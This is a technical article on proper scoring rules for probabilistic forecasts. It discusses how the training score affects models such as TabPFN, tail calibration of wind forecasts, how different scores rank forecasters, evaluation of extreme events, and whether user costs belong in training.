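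The Brier score's gradient is small for unlikely outcomes, and a large vocabulary makes it far smaller. If a network starts by giving 32,000 tokens equal probability, the gradient with respect to the correct token's log-odds has a magnitude of almost 1 under the log score and about 1/16,000 under the Brier score. An optimiser that rescales its steps can compensate for gradients that are small everywhere, but it cannot fully correct an imbalance between likely and unlikely tokens.

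Shao and colleagues met a related problem with label smoothing, which deliberately spreads out a model's probabilities slightly to prevent overconfidence. In their example, one of 100 possible labels is certain to be correct, and the modeller wants a tenth of the probability spread evenly over all 100. The table gives the expected loss for predictions that are smoothed this way and for predictions that are not.

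| Score | Smoothed forecast | Forecast that ignores the request |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.778 | infinite |
| Brier | 0.188 | 0.198 |
| Spherical | −0.9011 | −0.9010 |

The smoothed forecast scores better under all three rules, but by only 0.0001 under the spherical score. In practice, such a small difference gave the models too weak a training signal to smooth. Shao and colleagues solved this by adding a log penalty for any label whose probability fell below the intended minimum. The combined score remained strictly proper.

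A year later, Damani and colleagues applied the Brier score to a model's stated confidence in its answer rather than to every token. Landsgesell and colleagues, who built the ScoringBench benchmark, cite the work on language generation as evidence that the choice of score matters beyond numerical forecasts.

### Fine-tuning a tabular model under different scores

The tabular experiments measured the predictive distributions directly. In a small experiment, Landsgesell and Knoll trained two identical networks for 100 passes through 1,600 examples, one with the log score and the other with the CRPS. In each example, the outcome followed one of two straight lines at random. Each network assigned a probability to each of 50 bins of possible outcomes.

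On 400 new examples, the network trained with the CRPS had a CRPS 26 per cent lower than the other network's, and lower squared and absolute errors. But the comparison did not include the log score, on which the other network might have done better. Both networks also stopped after the same number of passes over the data, so it is unclear whether the other network learned more slowly or used the data less efficiently. Landsgesell and Knoll mention both possibilities.

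Their main experiment used TabPFN, a neural network whose developers trained it in advance on many tables of data. Given a new table, it takes the rows with known outcomes as input and outputs a distribution for each remaining row, without any change to its weights. Landsgesell and Knoll started from a version called Real-TabPFN-2.5 and fine-tuned it with two scores that it had not trained on before:

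- the energy score with β = 1.8, which is close to the squared error of the forecast's mean
- the continuous ranked logarithmic score, or CRLS, which adds up log scores for the yes-or-no question at each threshold

The researchers used 20 datasets, on subjects such as house prices, bicycle rentals and taxi journeys, with at most 3,000 rows each. They split each dataset into training and test data five times and compared each fine-tuned model with the original on the same test rows. The interval score in the table is the width of the forecast's 95 per cent interval, plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside it.

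| Measure | Mean gain after tuning with energy score (median) | Mean gain after tuning with CRLS (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 4.3% (1.5%) | 0.7% (0.2%) |
| Root mean squared error | 2.2% (0.8%) | 1.7% (1.0%) |
| CRPS | 2.8% (0.8%) | – |
| CRLS | – | 2.3% (1.5%) |
| 95% interval score | 2.2% (0.9%) | 3.9% (1.8%) |

The first version of the paper, from early 2026, stressed that each fine-tuned model improved on the measures corresponding to its training score. For example, tuning with the CRLS improved the model's CRLS on 79 of 100 splits and worsened it on 18.

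These results do not establish that the score caused the gains. The comparison model had received no further training on the datasets, and further training might have helped under any score. The model tuned with the energy score also made its largest gain in absolute error, although its training score was much closer to squared error. One likely reason is that Landsgesell and Knoll used absolute error to decide when to stop training that model. They report that other stopping criteria gave strongly varying results. They did not report the energy score with β = 1.8, so this part of the experiment did not directly test whether training on a score improves that score.

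The pattern is less consistent in a later version, with Tizian Wenzel as a third author, where a fine-tuned model often did not rank best on the score used to train it. Within the energy family, models trained with β = 0.5 did well under every value of β used for evaluation.

The earlier examples suggest how this could happen. For a single-valued forecast, the energy score is the distance to the outcome raised to the power β. With β = 1.8, an observation ten times as far away pulls on the fit about six times as hard, and with β = 0.5, only about a third as hard. If a few extreme rows make the fit unstable, reducing their pull may improve even the squared error on new data, as the median did for Laplace errors. This is only a possible explanation, because the three authors say their experiments do not isolate the cause. Sampling error, the model's features and the stopping rule may all have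 contributed.

Landsgesell and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on the 101 datasets of ScoringBench, with at most 2,400 training rows in each split. Of the fine-tuned TabPFN models, the one trained with the CRLS had the best mean rank by CRPS, 11.08, against 18.21 for the original model. The benchmark also includes a version fine-tuned with the log score, which partly fills the gap in the earlier comparison. Its mean rank was 18.44, slightly worse than the original's, so further training alone did not produce the improvement.

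The improvement was consistent but small. The median CRPS across datasets was 0.377 for the model tuned with the CRLS and 0.378 for the original. Landsgesell and colleagues describe the effects of fine-tuning as often negligible, using a measure that divides the difference between two models' median scores by the spread of scores across datasets. This measure is insensitive here because the datasets vary greatly in difficulty. By the same measure, the gap between the leading model and a standard decision-tree model is also negligible, even though the tree model's median CRPS is about a quarter worse. For the fine-tuned models, however, the medians are almost equal.

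### Training for reliable extremes

Forecasts with similar average scores can differ greatly in the tails. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) studied this using three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They trained on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested on the following 15 months. They counted winds above 12.5 metres per second, about one observation in 40, as extreme.

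The check for ordinary calibration used the probability that each forecast gave to wind speeds at or below the observed one. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts. Tail calibration also requires that extreme winds occur as often as the forecasts imply on average, and that when one occurs, the part of the forecast above 12.5 is calibrated. A forecast can be calibrated overall without meeting either requirement.

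Wessel and colleagues compared three models:

- a linear model that outputs a normal distribution cut off at zero
- a neural network that outputs a distribution of the same shape
- a generative neural network that produces 250 possible wind speeds and has no fixed shape

All three models were trained with the CRPS, and none had reliable tails. The generative network is the most flexible of the three, yet all 100 trained versions of it were miscalibrated for extreme winds.

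They then trained the models with the CRPS plus an extra term. One such term was the threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts only the part of the distribution above 12.5. Another was a direct penalty for tail miscalibration, equal to the average distance between the observed values and perfectly calibrated ones. The table shows how each measure changed on the test data when the extra term had a weight of 5. Positive numbers are improvements.

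| Model | Added term | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | −4.8% | −187% | +65% |
| Linear | Weighted CRPS | −0.1% | −14% | +45% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −0.1% | −16% | +2% |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | −0.1% | +10% | +49% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −1.0% | −42% | +57% |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | −0.2% | +1% | +49% |

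The 187 per cent figure is large because the linear model's overall calibration was good to begin with. In absolute terms, the gain in the tail was larger than the loss elsewhere. The tail penalty also worsened the threshold-weighted CRPS for all three models, so their forecasts of extreme winds were better calibrated but less accurate by that score. Training with the weighted CRPS did less harm, improving tail calibration by 45 to 49 per cent with almost no loss in CRPS.

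The tail penalty is not a proper score. A forecaster could also avoid it by issuing the long-run distribution of wind speeds every day, ignoring all differences between days. Adding the penalty to a strictly proper score is still safe if the model can express the true distribution, which has no tail miscalibration and therefore still minimises the total, at least with unlimited data. The penalty has to include both requirements of tail calibration. When Wessel and colleagues penalised only the shape of the forecast above the threshold, that shape improved but every other measure got much worse, because the penalty did not cover errors in the predicted frequency of extreme winds.

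A simulation in the same paper shows what happens when a model cannot be calibrated both overall and in the upper tail. The modeller combines two forecasts, one calibrated overall but not in the upper tail, and the other calibrated in the upper tail but not overall. The modeller can choose only how much weight to give each. With 100,000 observations, optimising the log score puts a weight of 0.72 on the forecast that is calibrated overall. The combination has a better log score than either forecast alone, at 1.52 against 1.53 and 1.58, but it is calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. Increasing a penalty for overall miscalibration moves the weight on the first forecast towards 1, and increasing a penalty for tail miscalibration moves it towards 0. More data would not remove this trade-off, because no combination is calibrated in both senses.

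### Distortion or estimation error

A model has no belief before training, so it has no original forecast for the training score to distort. A person with a settled belief can distort a report by departing from that belief, though strictly proper scores give no reason to do so. When models fitted with different scores give different forecasts, a modeller can ask whether the difference would disappear with more data, longer training or a better model.

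The wind forecasts suggest that the effect of the training score depends on the model. Under the tail penalty, the linear model's tail improved but its overall calibration clearly worsened, as expected of a model with a fixed shape that can't fit both. The neural network's output has the same fixed shape, but with the weighted CRPS its tail calibration improved by 49 per cent, its overall calibration also improved, and its CRPS hardly changed. The original training had therefore not achieved the best calibration the network was capable of.

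Wessel and colleagues also found out why by training the neural network 100 times with the CRPS on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the random order of the training steps. The 100 networks had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some were fairly reliable for extreme winds and others were badly wrong. The CRPS was so insensitive to the tail that the reliability of each network's tail forecasts depended on chance. Adding either tail term greatly reduced this variation. The tail penalty could slightly worsen networks whose tails were already reliable, because it added noise to the estimates.

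If one network trained with the CRPS and one trained with the log score give different probabilities for a storm, two networks trained with the CRPS might differ just as much. A modeller can check by training several networks under each score. A gap between scores that is no larger than the gap between repeated runs is not evidence that the choice of score matters. If the gap is larger, repeating the comparison with more data helps to identify the cause, because more data reduces sampling error but not a compromise forced by the model. Landsgesell and colleagues limited each dataset to 1,000, 2,000 or 8,000 rows and found that the order of the models remained stable. This doesn't yet show what caused the differences they found, because the gaps between models can shrink without changing their order.

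## How the score decides which imperfect forecast ranks first

Benchmarks, contests and weather services have to rank forecasts regardless of what caused their errors. In the first rain example, where the true probability was 0.7, a forecaster who always said 0.99 beat one who always said 0.40 under the Brier score but lost under the log score. Schervish's theorem, which treats a score as the combined losses of many clients, shows why scores can disagree in this way and when they cannot.

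### One client at a time

As before, clients whose threshold c is below the forecast protect against rain and lose c if the day stays dry, while the others lose 1 − c if it rains. With a weight w(c) for each threshold, the total losses for a forecast of p are

S(p, 1) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, from p to 1
S(p, 0) = ∫ c w(c) dc, from 0 to p.

A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − p)² on a wet day and p² on a dry one, which is the Brier score. With the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), 1 − c cancels on a wet day, leaving the integral of 1/c from p to 1, which is −log p. On a dry day c cancels and the result is −log(1 − p), so this weight gives the log score. Some authors use a weight of 1 for the Brier score, which halves it without changing any ranking.

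The forecasts of 0.99 and 0.40 lead to different actions only for clients with thresholds between those numbers, who protect if the forecast is 0.99 but not if it is 0.40. For a client with threshold c, the average loss is 0.3c with protection and 0.7(1 − c) without it. Protecting therefore changes the average loss by c − 0.7, so clients with thresholds below 0.7 are better off with the forecast of 0.99, and those with thresholds above 0.7 are better off with 0.40.

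Under the Brier score, the two groups' advantages total 0.090 and 0.084, so the forecast of 0.99 narrowly wins. Under the log score, they total 0.184 and 0.778, so 0.99 loses, because the log score's weight rises from about 5 at a threshold of 0.7 to about 101 at 0.99.

If both forecasts err on the same side of the true probability, this conflict does not arise. When the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.6 serves every client at least as well as 0.4, so no proper scoring rule gives 0.4 a better expected score.

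### When every proper score agrees

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, propose plotting each forecaster's average loss at every threshold as a curve. They call the plot a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy, who pointed out in 1977 that rankings can depend on the score. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper score. If the curves cross, each forecaster does better under some proper scores.

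The barometer example from the discussion of learning shows both cases. Rain has probability 0.9 when the barometer is falling, 0.4 when it is not, and 0.7 overall. The first forecaster ignores the barometer and always reports 0.7. The second reads it and reports 0.9 or 0.4. The third reads it but exaggerates, reporting 0.99 or 0.1.

| | Always 0.7 | Reports 0.9 or 0.4 | Reports 0.99 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
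| Loss at threshold 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.140 |
| Loss at threshold 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| Loss at threshold 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Loss at threshold 0.8 | 0.140 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Loss at threshold 0.95 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.065 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.150 | 0.191 |
| Log score | 0.611 | 0.464 | 0.675 |

The second forecaster does at least as well as the others at every threshold, and so ranks first under every strictly proper score. The first and third forecasters' curves cross. The Brier score ranks the exaggerated forecasts above the constant 0.7, but the log score ranks them below it.

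Ehm and colleagues cite a general theorem that Hajo Holzmann and Matthias Eulert proved in 2014. Suppose one forecaster knows everything that another knows and more, and both report the true probability given what they know. Then the better-informed forecaster does at least as well on average under every proper score. This forecaster could have copied the other's report, but under a proper score, copying is no better on average than reporting the probability given everything they know. The same argument works for distributions of amounts.

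Both conditions are necessary. The third forecaster has more information than the first but doesn't report the right probabilities. Calibration without nested information isn't enough either. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster says 0 on a tenth of days and 1 on another tenth, is always right on those days, and says 0.5 otherwise. The other says 0.27 on half the days and 0.73 on the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet the second ranks higher under the Brier score (0.197 against 0.200) and the first ranks higher under the log score (0.555 against 0.583). Ehm and colleagues quote the economist Andrew Patton's warning that real forecasts are hardly ever ideal, so rankings that depend on the score are a normal risk.

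With a finite record, each average loss changes in a straight line between neighbouring forecast values and can jump only at those values, so an analyst need only compare the two curves on either side of each jump, rather than at every threshold. The difference between the curves is still subject to sampling error, so when Ehm and colleagues compare two methods of forecasting wind speed at a wind farm, they plot that difference with a 95 per cent confidence band at each threshold.

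That comparison concerns forecasts of the mean, and the clients are investors. An investor can pay a price θ for something that will turn out to be worth y, and buys when the forecast mean exceeds θ. A wrong decision costs the difference between y and θ. Squared error gives every price the same weight, while other scores that are consistent for the mean give more weight to high or low prices.

When the forecast is a full distribution of rainfall, a client has to choose a rainfall amount as well as a probability threshold, for example protecting if the probability of more than 20 mm exceeds 0.1. The CRPS gives equal weight to every such pair. But one forecast can be at least as good for all these clients and still have a worse log score. Suppose that dry weather, light rain and heavy rain each have probability 1/3. Forecast A gives them (0.59, 0.08, 0.33) and forecast B gives them (0.60, 0.30,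 0.10). A's probability of a dry day is slightly closer to the truth, and its probability of heavy rain is much closer. No client who asks only whether the rain will exceed some level does worse with A. Yet B has the better (lower) expected log score, 1.339 against 1.387, because A gives light rain so little probability. So with more than two outcomes, a Murphy diagram of this kind cannot show that a forecast is better under every proper score.

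### Small errors everywhere or one large error

Landsgesell and Knoll give a simple example in which two forecasts of a numerical outcome swap ranks when the score changes. The outcome is an exact, known function of a predictor that ranges from −3 to 3. At each value of the predictor, each forecast gives a single outcome with certainty. Forecast A is wrong by 0.1 everywhere, while forecast B is wrong by 2 on a stretch of length 0.4, one fifteenth of the range, and exact elsewhere.

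For certain forecasts, the energy score is the size of the error raised to the power β, so the average scores are 0.1^β for A and 2^β/15 for B. They are equal when 20^β = 15, which gives β = log 15 / log 20 ≈ 0.90. B wins for smaller values of β and A for larger ones:

| β | A | B | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.631 | 0.077 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.316 | 0.094 | B |
| 1 (CRPS) | 0.100 | 0.133 | A |
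| 1.8 | 0.016 | 0.232 | A |

Every score in the table is strictly proper. When β is close to zero, the score almost counts how often a forecast is wrong by any amount, and A is always wrong. When β is close to 2, the score is nearly the squared error, so B's error on the short stretch counts 400 times as much as A's error at any one point. B therefore suits a user who can tolerate no error at all, while A suits one whose damage rises steeply with the size of the error.

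The ranking near β = 1 changes easily. In the first version of the paper, B's faulty stretch is a twentieth of the range, which would move the crossing point to exactly 1. B's published rank near that value also differs between versions, from fourth to second among five forecasts.

### Ten people and 21 questions

Examples like these can be built to make scores disagree, so it matters how often scores rank real forecasters differently. Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein wrote in 1970 that different scores lead to essentially the same rankings, and this was the usual view for a long time. In 2007 Eric Bickel found that rankings by the Brier, log and spherical scores were highly correlated, although individual forecasters could gain or lose many places.

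Merkle and Steyvers (2013) tested this in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, using data from a website where the public forecast world events. The site had more than 1,000 forecasters and more than 200 questions, but people chose which questions to answer, so few answered the same set. Merkle and Steyvers ranked ten people who had all forecast the same 21 yes-or-no events, using the Brier score, the log score and a third strictly proper score with weight c⁸(1 − c)². This weight peaks at a threshold of 0.8, so the third score mostly reflects clients who act only on high probabilities. The table shows five of the ten people.

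| Forecaster | Rank by Brier score | Rank by log score | Rank by high-threshold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| No. 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| No. 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No. 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| No. 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The rank correlation between the Brier and log rankings was only 0.15, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The Brier and high-threshold rankings had a correlation of 0.81, but the sixth-placed forecaster still moved to first. Forecaster No. 1 came last under the log score because they tended to give probabilities near 0 or 1, and a few of these were badly wrong.

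The correlation of 0.15 is weak evidence for a general claim. With only ten people, its rough 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.7. Without forecaster No. 1, the correlation between the rankings of the other nine rises to 0.38. Merkle and Steyvers caution that the correlations might vary less with more forecasters. The result does show that a handful of overconfident forecasts can overturn a ranking. It concerns human forecasters, although later work on machine learning cites it as evidence about ranking models.

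Merkle and Steyvers recommend choosing the weights to fit the subject. On the website, "yes" usually meant a change from the status quo, such as a new conflict or a new head of government, and users might care more about missing such a change than about a false alarm. But weights can be too concentrated. With the weight c²⁹(1 − c)⁸⁹, nearly all the clients have thresholds around 0.25, so someone who always says 0.85 and someone who always says 0.5 get practically the same score. Merkle and Steyvers call such a score "practically non-strict" because an honest report is still the unique best one, but its advantage over many other reports is too small to notice.

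### Fifty-one models on 101 datasets

ScoringBench, whose fine-tuned models appeared in the previous section, offers a much larger comparison. For the October 2026 version, Landsgesell and colleagues evaluated 51 models on 101 datasets, with subjects from house prices to aircraft control. The models include decision trees, conventional neural networks, and pretrained networks such as TabPFN and TabICL. They split each dataset into five parts and tested each model on every part in turn.

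For each score, one method ranks the models on every dataset and averages the ranks. This prevents a dataset with large numbers from dominating, but it ignores how far apart the models are. A second method therefore measures how many standard deviations each model is from the average model on the same dataset. The two methods produce similar rankings, with an average correlation of about 0.97 across the scores.

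The next table gives ranks out of 51 under the first method, from the leaderboards of 8 September 2026. The interval score described earlier now uses 90 per cent intervals, and the root mean squared error uses only the forecast's mean.

| Model | CRPS | 90% interval score | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TabPFN-3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TabPFN-2.5 tuned with CRLS | 3 | 3 | 3 |
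| TabICLv2 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| TabPFN-2.5 tuned with squared error | 14 | 18 | 5 |
| TabPFN-2.5 tuned with interval score | 26 | 17 | 28 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 28 | 28 | 22 |
| TabICLv2 with conformal adjustment | 31 | 32 | 30 |
| Forest diffusion flow | 41 | 50 | 34 |

The top models are the same under all three measures, and most changes in rank occur further down. Choosing the wrong measure would seldom mislead someone looking for the single best model on this list, but it could mislead someone comparing two models in the middle of the ranking.

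The positions exaggerate those movements. By CRPS, the models from fourth to 22nd place have mean ranks between 11.9 and 16.8, less than five places apart. With this many models and datasets, two models differ significantly on the benchmark's test only if their mean ranks are roughly eight places apart. TabICLv2's rise from 12th to fifth corresponds to a change in mean rank from 14.1 to 12.6. The first 28 models have median CRPS values between 0.373 and 0.396, although these medians are a rough guide because the datasets use different units.

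The conformal adjustment shows why using a proper score at all matters. Conformal methods use past errors to correct a model's intervals so that the intervals contain the outcome about as often as they should. The adjustment moved TabICLv2 from fifth to 32nd place by interval score. Landsgesell and colleagues explain that TabICLv2 had already been trained on a close approximation to the CRPS, which rewards calibration and sharpness together, and that the adjustment spoiled the distribution it had learned.

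Some differences between rankings may come from how the benchmark processes forecasts. Its models produce quantiles, samples, histograms or densities, which Landsgesell and colleagues convert into histograms. Density-based scores also require smoothing when a forecast puts probability on a single value, but the CRPS doesn't. Landsgesell and Knoll report that density-based scores agree more closely with one another than with energy scores. The smoothing could explain part of this pattern, though the scores also reward different things.

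The results of ScoringBench and the study of ten forecasters are therefore compatible. In ScoringBench, the leading models have a broad advantage that shows up on three quite different measures. In the other study, the ten people had different strengths and answered so few questions that each extreme forecast had a large influence on the scores.

### Judging forecasts of extreme events

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch et al., 2015) points out that if forecasts are evaluated only after a catastrophe, such as a flood, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy. A strictly proper score does not prevent this, because its guarantee that honest forecasts score best applies to the average over all days.

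Suppose daily rainfall follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 mm. An honest forecaster reports this distribution every day, and an alarmist reports an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 mm. About one day in 55 has more than 20 mm of rain.

| Evaluation | Honest forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS on days above 20 mm only | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| CRPS on all days | 2.5 | 7.0 |
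| CRPS above 20 mm, on all days | 0.09 | 1.39 |

The alarmist wins easily when only the very wet days are scored. The remedy is to weight the thresholds instead of selecting days by their outcomes. The last row does this using the threshold-weighted CRPS described earlier, with weight 1 above 20 mm and 0 below. This score concentrates on heavy rain, as the evaluator wants, but it counts every day, so it also penalizes the alarmist for giving heavy rain too much probability on days when none falls.

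Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan, who developed weighted versions of the CRPS in 2011, also allowed the weights to depend on quantile levels. This is useful when datasets measure amounts in different units. ScoringBench, for example, emphasises the upper tail by weighting each quantile level τ by τ², so the 0.9 quantile gets 81 times the weight of the 0.1 quantile on every dataset.

Selecting by outcome is misleading even if nobody exaggerates. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and asks whether its forecast was at fault. Suppose the shop's daily demand forecasts average 100 boxes with a standard deviation of 20, and actual demand varies around each forecast with the same standard deviation. All the forecasts are correct. Yet on days when customers want 160 boxes, the average forecast is only 130, because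 such days usually combine a high forecast with an unexpected surge. The manager would wrongly conclude that the forecasts are too low for busy days. If the manager instead selects days with a forecast of 160, average demand matches the forecast.

Ranking forecasts of rare events can take years of data, and weighting the score does not add information about those events. Suppose there is a flood on one day in 100, one forecaster always gives a probability of 0.01, and another always gives 0.02. With the Brier score, it takes about 1,100 days, or three years, to rank the right forecaster first with probability 0.95. If there is a flood on one day in 1,000 and the forecasts are 0.001 and 0.002, it takes about 30 years.

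Landsgesell and Knoll cite Brehmer and Strokorb for the result that, under certain conditions, no score can elicit some features of a distribution's tail. One example is a number that describes how fast the probability of a flood falls towards zero as its size increases. Let F be a distribution with a light tail and G one with a heavy tail, and let f and g be their values of this number. If we mix F with any amount of G, however small, the heavy tail dominates for large enough floods, so the mixture's number is also g.

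Suppose some score always made the right answer the unique best report. Then for every such mixture, reporting g would have a lower expected score than reporting f. As the share of G shrinks to zero, the expected scores approach those under F, provided they are finite. Reporting g would then be at least as good as reporting f when the truth is F, which contradicts the assumption that f is the unique best report. So no such score exists, even one that weights the extremes more heavily. An insurer who needs this number has to rely on assumptions about the shape of the tail, which the scores cannot test reliably.

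### Several quantities at once

Forecasters often predict several related quantities, such as wind speeds at ten sites. An electricity company needs to know how likely the wind is to drop at all ten at once, which depends on the correlations between sites. The energy score is strictly proper for such forecasts, but it can be much less sensitive to wrong correlations than to small errors at individual sites.

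Suppose the wind speeds, measured in standard deviations from their means, are normal. The speeds at two of the ten sites have a correlation of 0.8, and the rest are independent. One forecaster gets the distribution at each site right but treats all ten as independent. A second gets the correlations right but puts the mean at one of the other sites 0.2 standard deviations too high.

| Regret | Ignores the correlation | Small error in one mean |
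|---|---|---|
| Energy score (β = 1) | 0.0031 | 0.0044 |
| Log score | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Variogram score | 0.78 | 0.002 |

The energy score ranks the forecaster who ignores the correlation above the one with a slightly wrong mean, while the other two scores reverse that order by a wide margin. The energy score measures the distance between whole sets of wind speeds, and the correlation between two sites has little effect on a distance across ten. Ignoring the correlation raises the expected energy score by 2.9 per cent with only the two correlated sites, but by only 0.14 per cent with all ten.

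The variogram score, which Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill proposed in 2015, compares the observed difference between each pair of sites with the difference that the forecast leads one to expect:

Σ (|y_j − y_k| − E|X_j − X_k|)².

The sum covers all pairs, and other versions raise the differences to a power or weight the pairs. This score detects errors in correlation well, but it is not strictly proper. Because it uses only differences between sites, a forecaster could add 10 metres per second to the forecast at every site without changing the score. Adding this score to a strictly proper one makes the total strictly proper, but the ranking then depends on how the two are weighted.

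Landsgesell and colleagues, citing a study by Pierre Pinson and Julija Tastu, report that multivariate scores distinguish less well between forecasts as the number of quantities grows. ScoringBench avoids the problem for now by including only datasets with a single outcome. In small samples, estimation errors at individual sites can easily exceed the 0.2 standard deviations in the example, and the energy score may then be a poor guide to which forecaster understands how values at the sites vary together.

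## Training on the user's loss or applying it afterwards

A user with one decision to make may care little which forecast ranks first under a general-purpose score. Suppose a builder decides each day whether to cover a site. The loss is 1 if the builder covers it needlessly and 4 if the builder leaves it open on a wet day. If rain has probability q, the expected loss is 1 − q with the site covered and 4q with it open, so the builder should cover it whenever q is above 0.2.

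A modeller can train a model to give undistorted probabilities and let the builder apply the cut-off of 0.2, or can weight the training so that a missed wet day counts four times as much as a false alarm. Both approaches lead to the same decisions if the model has nothing left to learn, but they can lead to different decisions if the model is imperfect or if someone else uses its output.

### Weighting wet and dry days

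A common way to build in costs is to multiply the log score by a weight w₁ on wet days and w₀ on dry days. A forecaster who believes q and reports p then expects to lose

−w₁q log p − w₀(1 − q) log(1 − p).

Setting the slope to zero gives w₁q/p = w₀(1 − q)/(1 − p), so the best report is

p = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

With weights of 4 and 1, a belief of 0.2 becomes a report of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.5. The weights multiply the odds of rain by 4, from 1:4 to 1:1.

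| Belief | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best report | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The builder can now use a cut-off of 0.5, which many classification programs apply by default. The report is no longer the probability of rain, but anyone who knows the weights can recover that probability by dividing the odds by 4:

q = w₀p / (w₀p + w₁(1 − p)).

Now suppose a concert organiser receives the same reports but doesn't know about the weights. Cancelling needlessly costs the organiser 2 and a rained-off concert costs 3, so the organiser should cancel when the probability of rain is above 0.4. When the report is 0.5, the organiser cancels, even though the true probability is 0.2. The expected cost of cancelling is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, compared with 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for going ahead. The organiser will cancel whenever the true probability is above 1/7.

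### Tailoring the score without moving the best report

A tailored proper score also makes some errors count more, but the honest report remains the best one. The modeller weights the thresholds in Schervish's theorem instead of wet and dry days. For users like the builder, thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3 might get a weight of 20, while all others keep the Brier score's weight of 2.

A forecaster who believes 0.2 should still report 0.2, but now has more reason to study days of this kind. Research that will move the probability from 0.2 to either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal chances, lowers the expected loss by 0.1. Research that will move it from 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.7 lowers the expected loss by only 0.01. Under the Brier score, each would lower it by 0.01. The concert organiser can use the resulting forecasts without conversion, although they may be less accurate near 0.4 than those from a model trained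 for that threshold.

Landsgesell and Knoll suggest the weighted CRPS for forecasts of amounts when some errors matter more than others, as in energy and weather forecasting. They also cite Johnstone and colleagues, who in 2011 derived tailored scores from a user's utility.

If the modeller puts all the weight on the threshold 0.2, the score becomes the builder's decision loss. It then depends only on whether the report is above or below 0.2, so it is no longer strictly proper and gives the forecaster no reason to provide the information other users need.

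### The case for keeping costs out of training

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that training a model on a user's loss function can make it learn less, which then hurts every user, including the one whose loss function was used.

In his model, training determines how far the learned probabilities spread out around the overall frequency of the event. A model that has learned nothing gives every day the same probability, and a better-informed one separates likely wet days from likely dry ones. Training minimises

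average of H(Q) + C(Q),

where Q is the learned probability, which varies from day to day, and H is the concave curve of lowest attainable expected losses. C(Q) is the cost of learning, which stands for limited data, limited capacity, penalties on complexity and early stopping. Spreading out the probabilities lowers the average of H, and it does so more when H is strongly curved. If weighting the errors flattens H, the model gains less from learning and settles for probabilities closer to the overall frequency.

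Suppose rain has an overall probability of 0.15. Neutral training separates days with a probability of 0.05 from equally common days with a probability of 0.25. The builder covers the site only on the second kind of day, and the average cost is ½(0.05 × 4) + ½(0.75 × 1) = 0.475. If weighted training separates the days only into 0.12 and 0.18, even after conversion back to probabilities, the builder never covers the site and the average cost is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6. Changing the cut-off cannot help, because the model no longer separates out the days on which covering the site would lower the average cost.

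Gans proves that, under his assumptions, neutral training is at least as good as training on the user's loss for every user who maximises expected utility. If learning uses no resources, the two methods perform equally well.

In *Misaligned by Design* (2025), David Autor, Andrew Caplin, Daniel Martin and Philip Marx found some experimental support for applying the loss afterwards. They compared training on a weighted loss with training on the unweighted loss and then adjusting the predictions. Over five runs of each, the adjusted predictions consistently had a lower weighted loss on test data than the predictions of the model trained to minimise that loss. They attribute this to suppressed learning under the weighted loss. The consistency across runs makes it unlikely that a lucky starting point explains the result, but the result may not hold for other models or tasks.

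Gans's theorem also depends on how the modeller scales the weights. Once someone converts the weighted reports back to beliefs, the curvature of H at q is that of the ordinary log score multiplied by

w₀w₁ / (w₀(1 − q) + w₁q).

The builder's costs fix only the ratio of the weights, and all three pairs below lead to the same reports:

| Weights on wet and dry days | Factor near q = 0 | Factor at q = 0.2 | Factor near q = 1 |
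|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

Gans's condition holds only in the last row, where the weights never strengthen the incentive to learn. Weights of 4 and 1 never weaken it, and the model may learn more than it would under neutral training. The weights in the middle row strengthen the incentive below 0.2 and weaken it above. Gans acknowledges that neither weight may exceed 1 and that modellers have to check this. Multiplying a loss by 4 has the same effect as dividing the complexity penalty by 4, so a fair experiment would have to tune that penalty separately for each method.

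Another assumption is that the results of different training methods can be ordered from less to more informative. This assumption fails if, for example, a network has only enough capacity to distinguish days with a 0.1 chance of rain from days with a 0.3 chance, or days with a 0.7 chance from days with a 0.9 chance, but not both. Neither skill is more informative in general, but only the first helps the builder. Gans calls the assumption a substantive restriction, and tailored scores are useful mainly when it fails.

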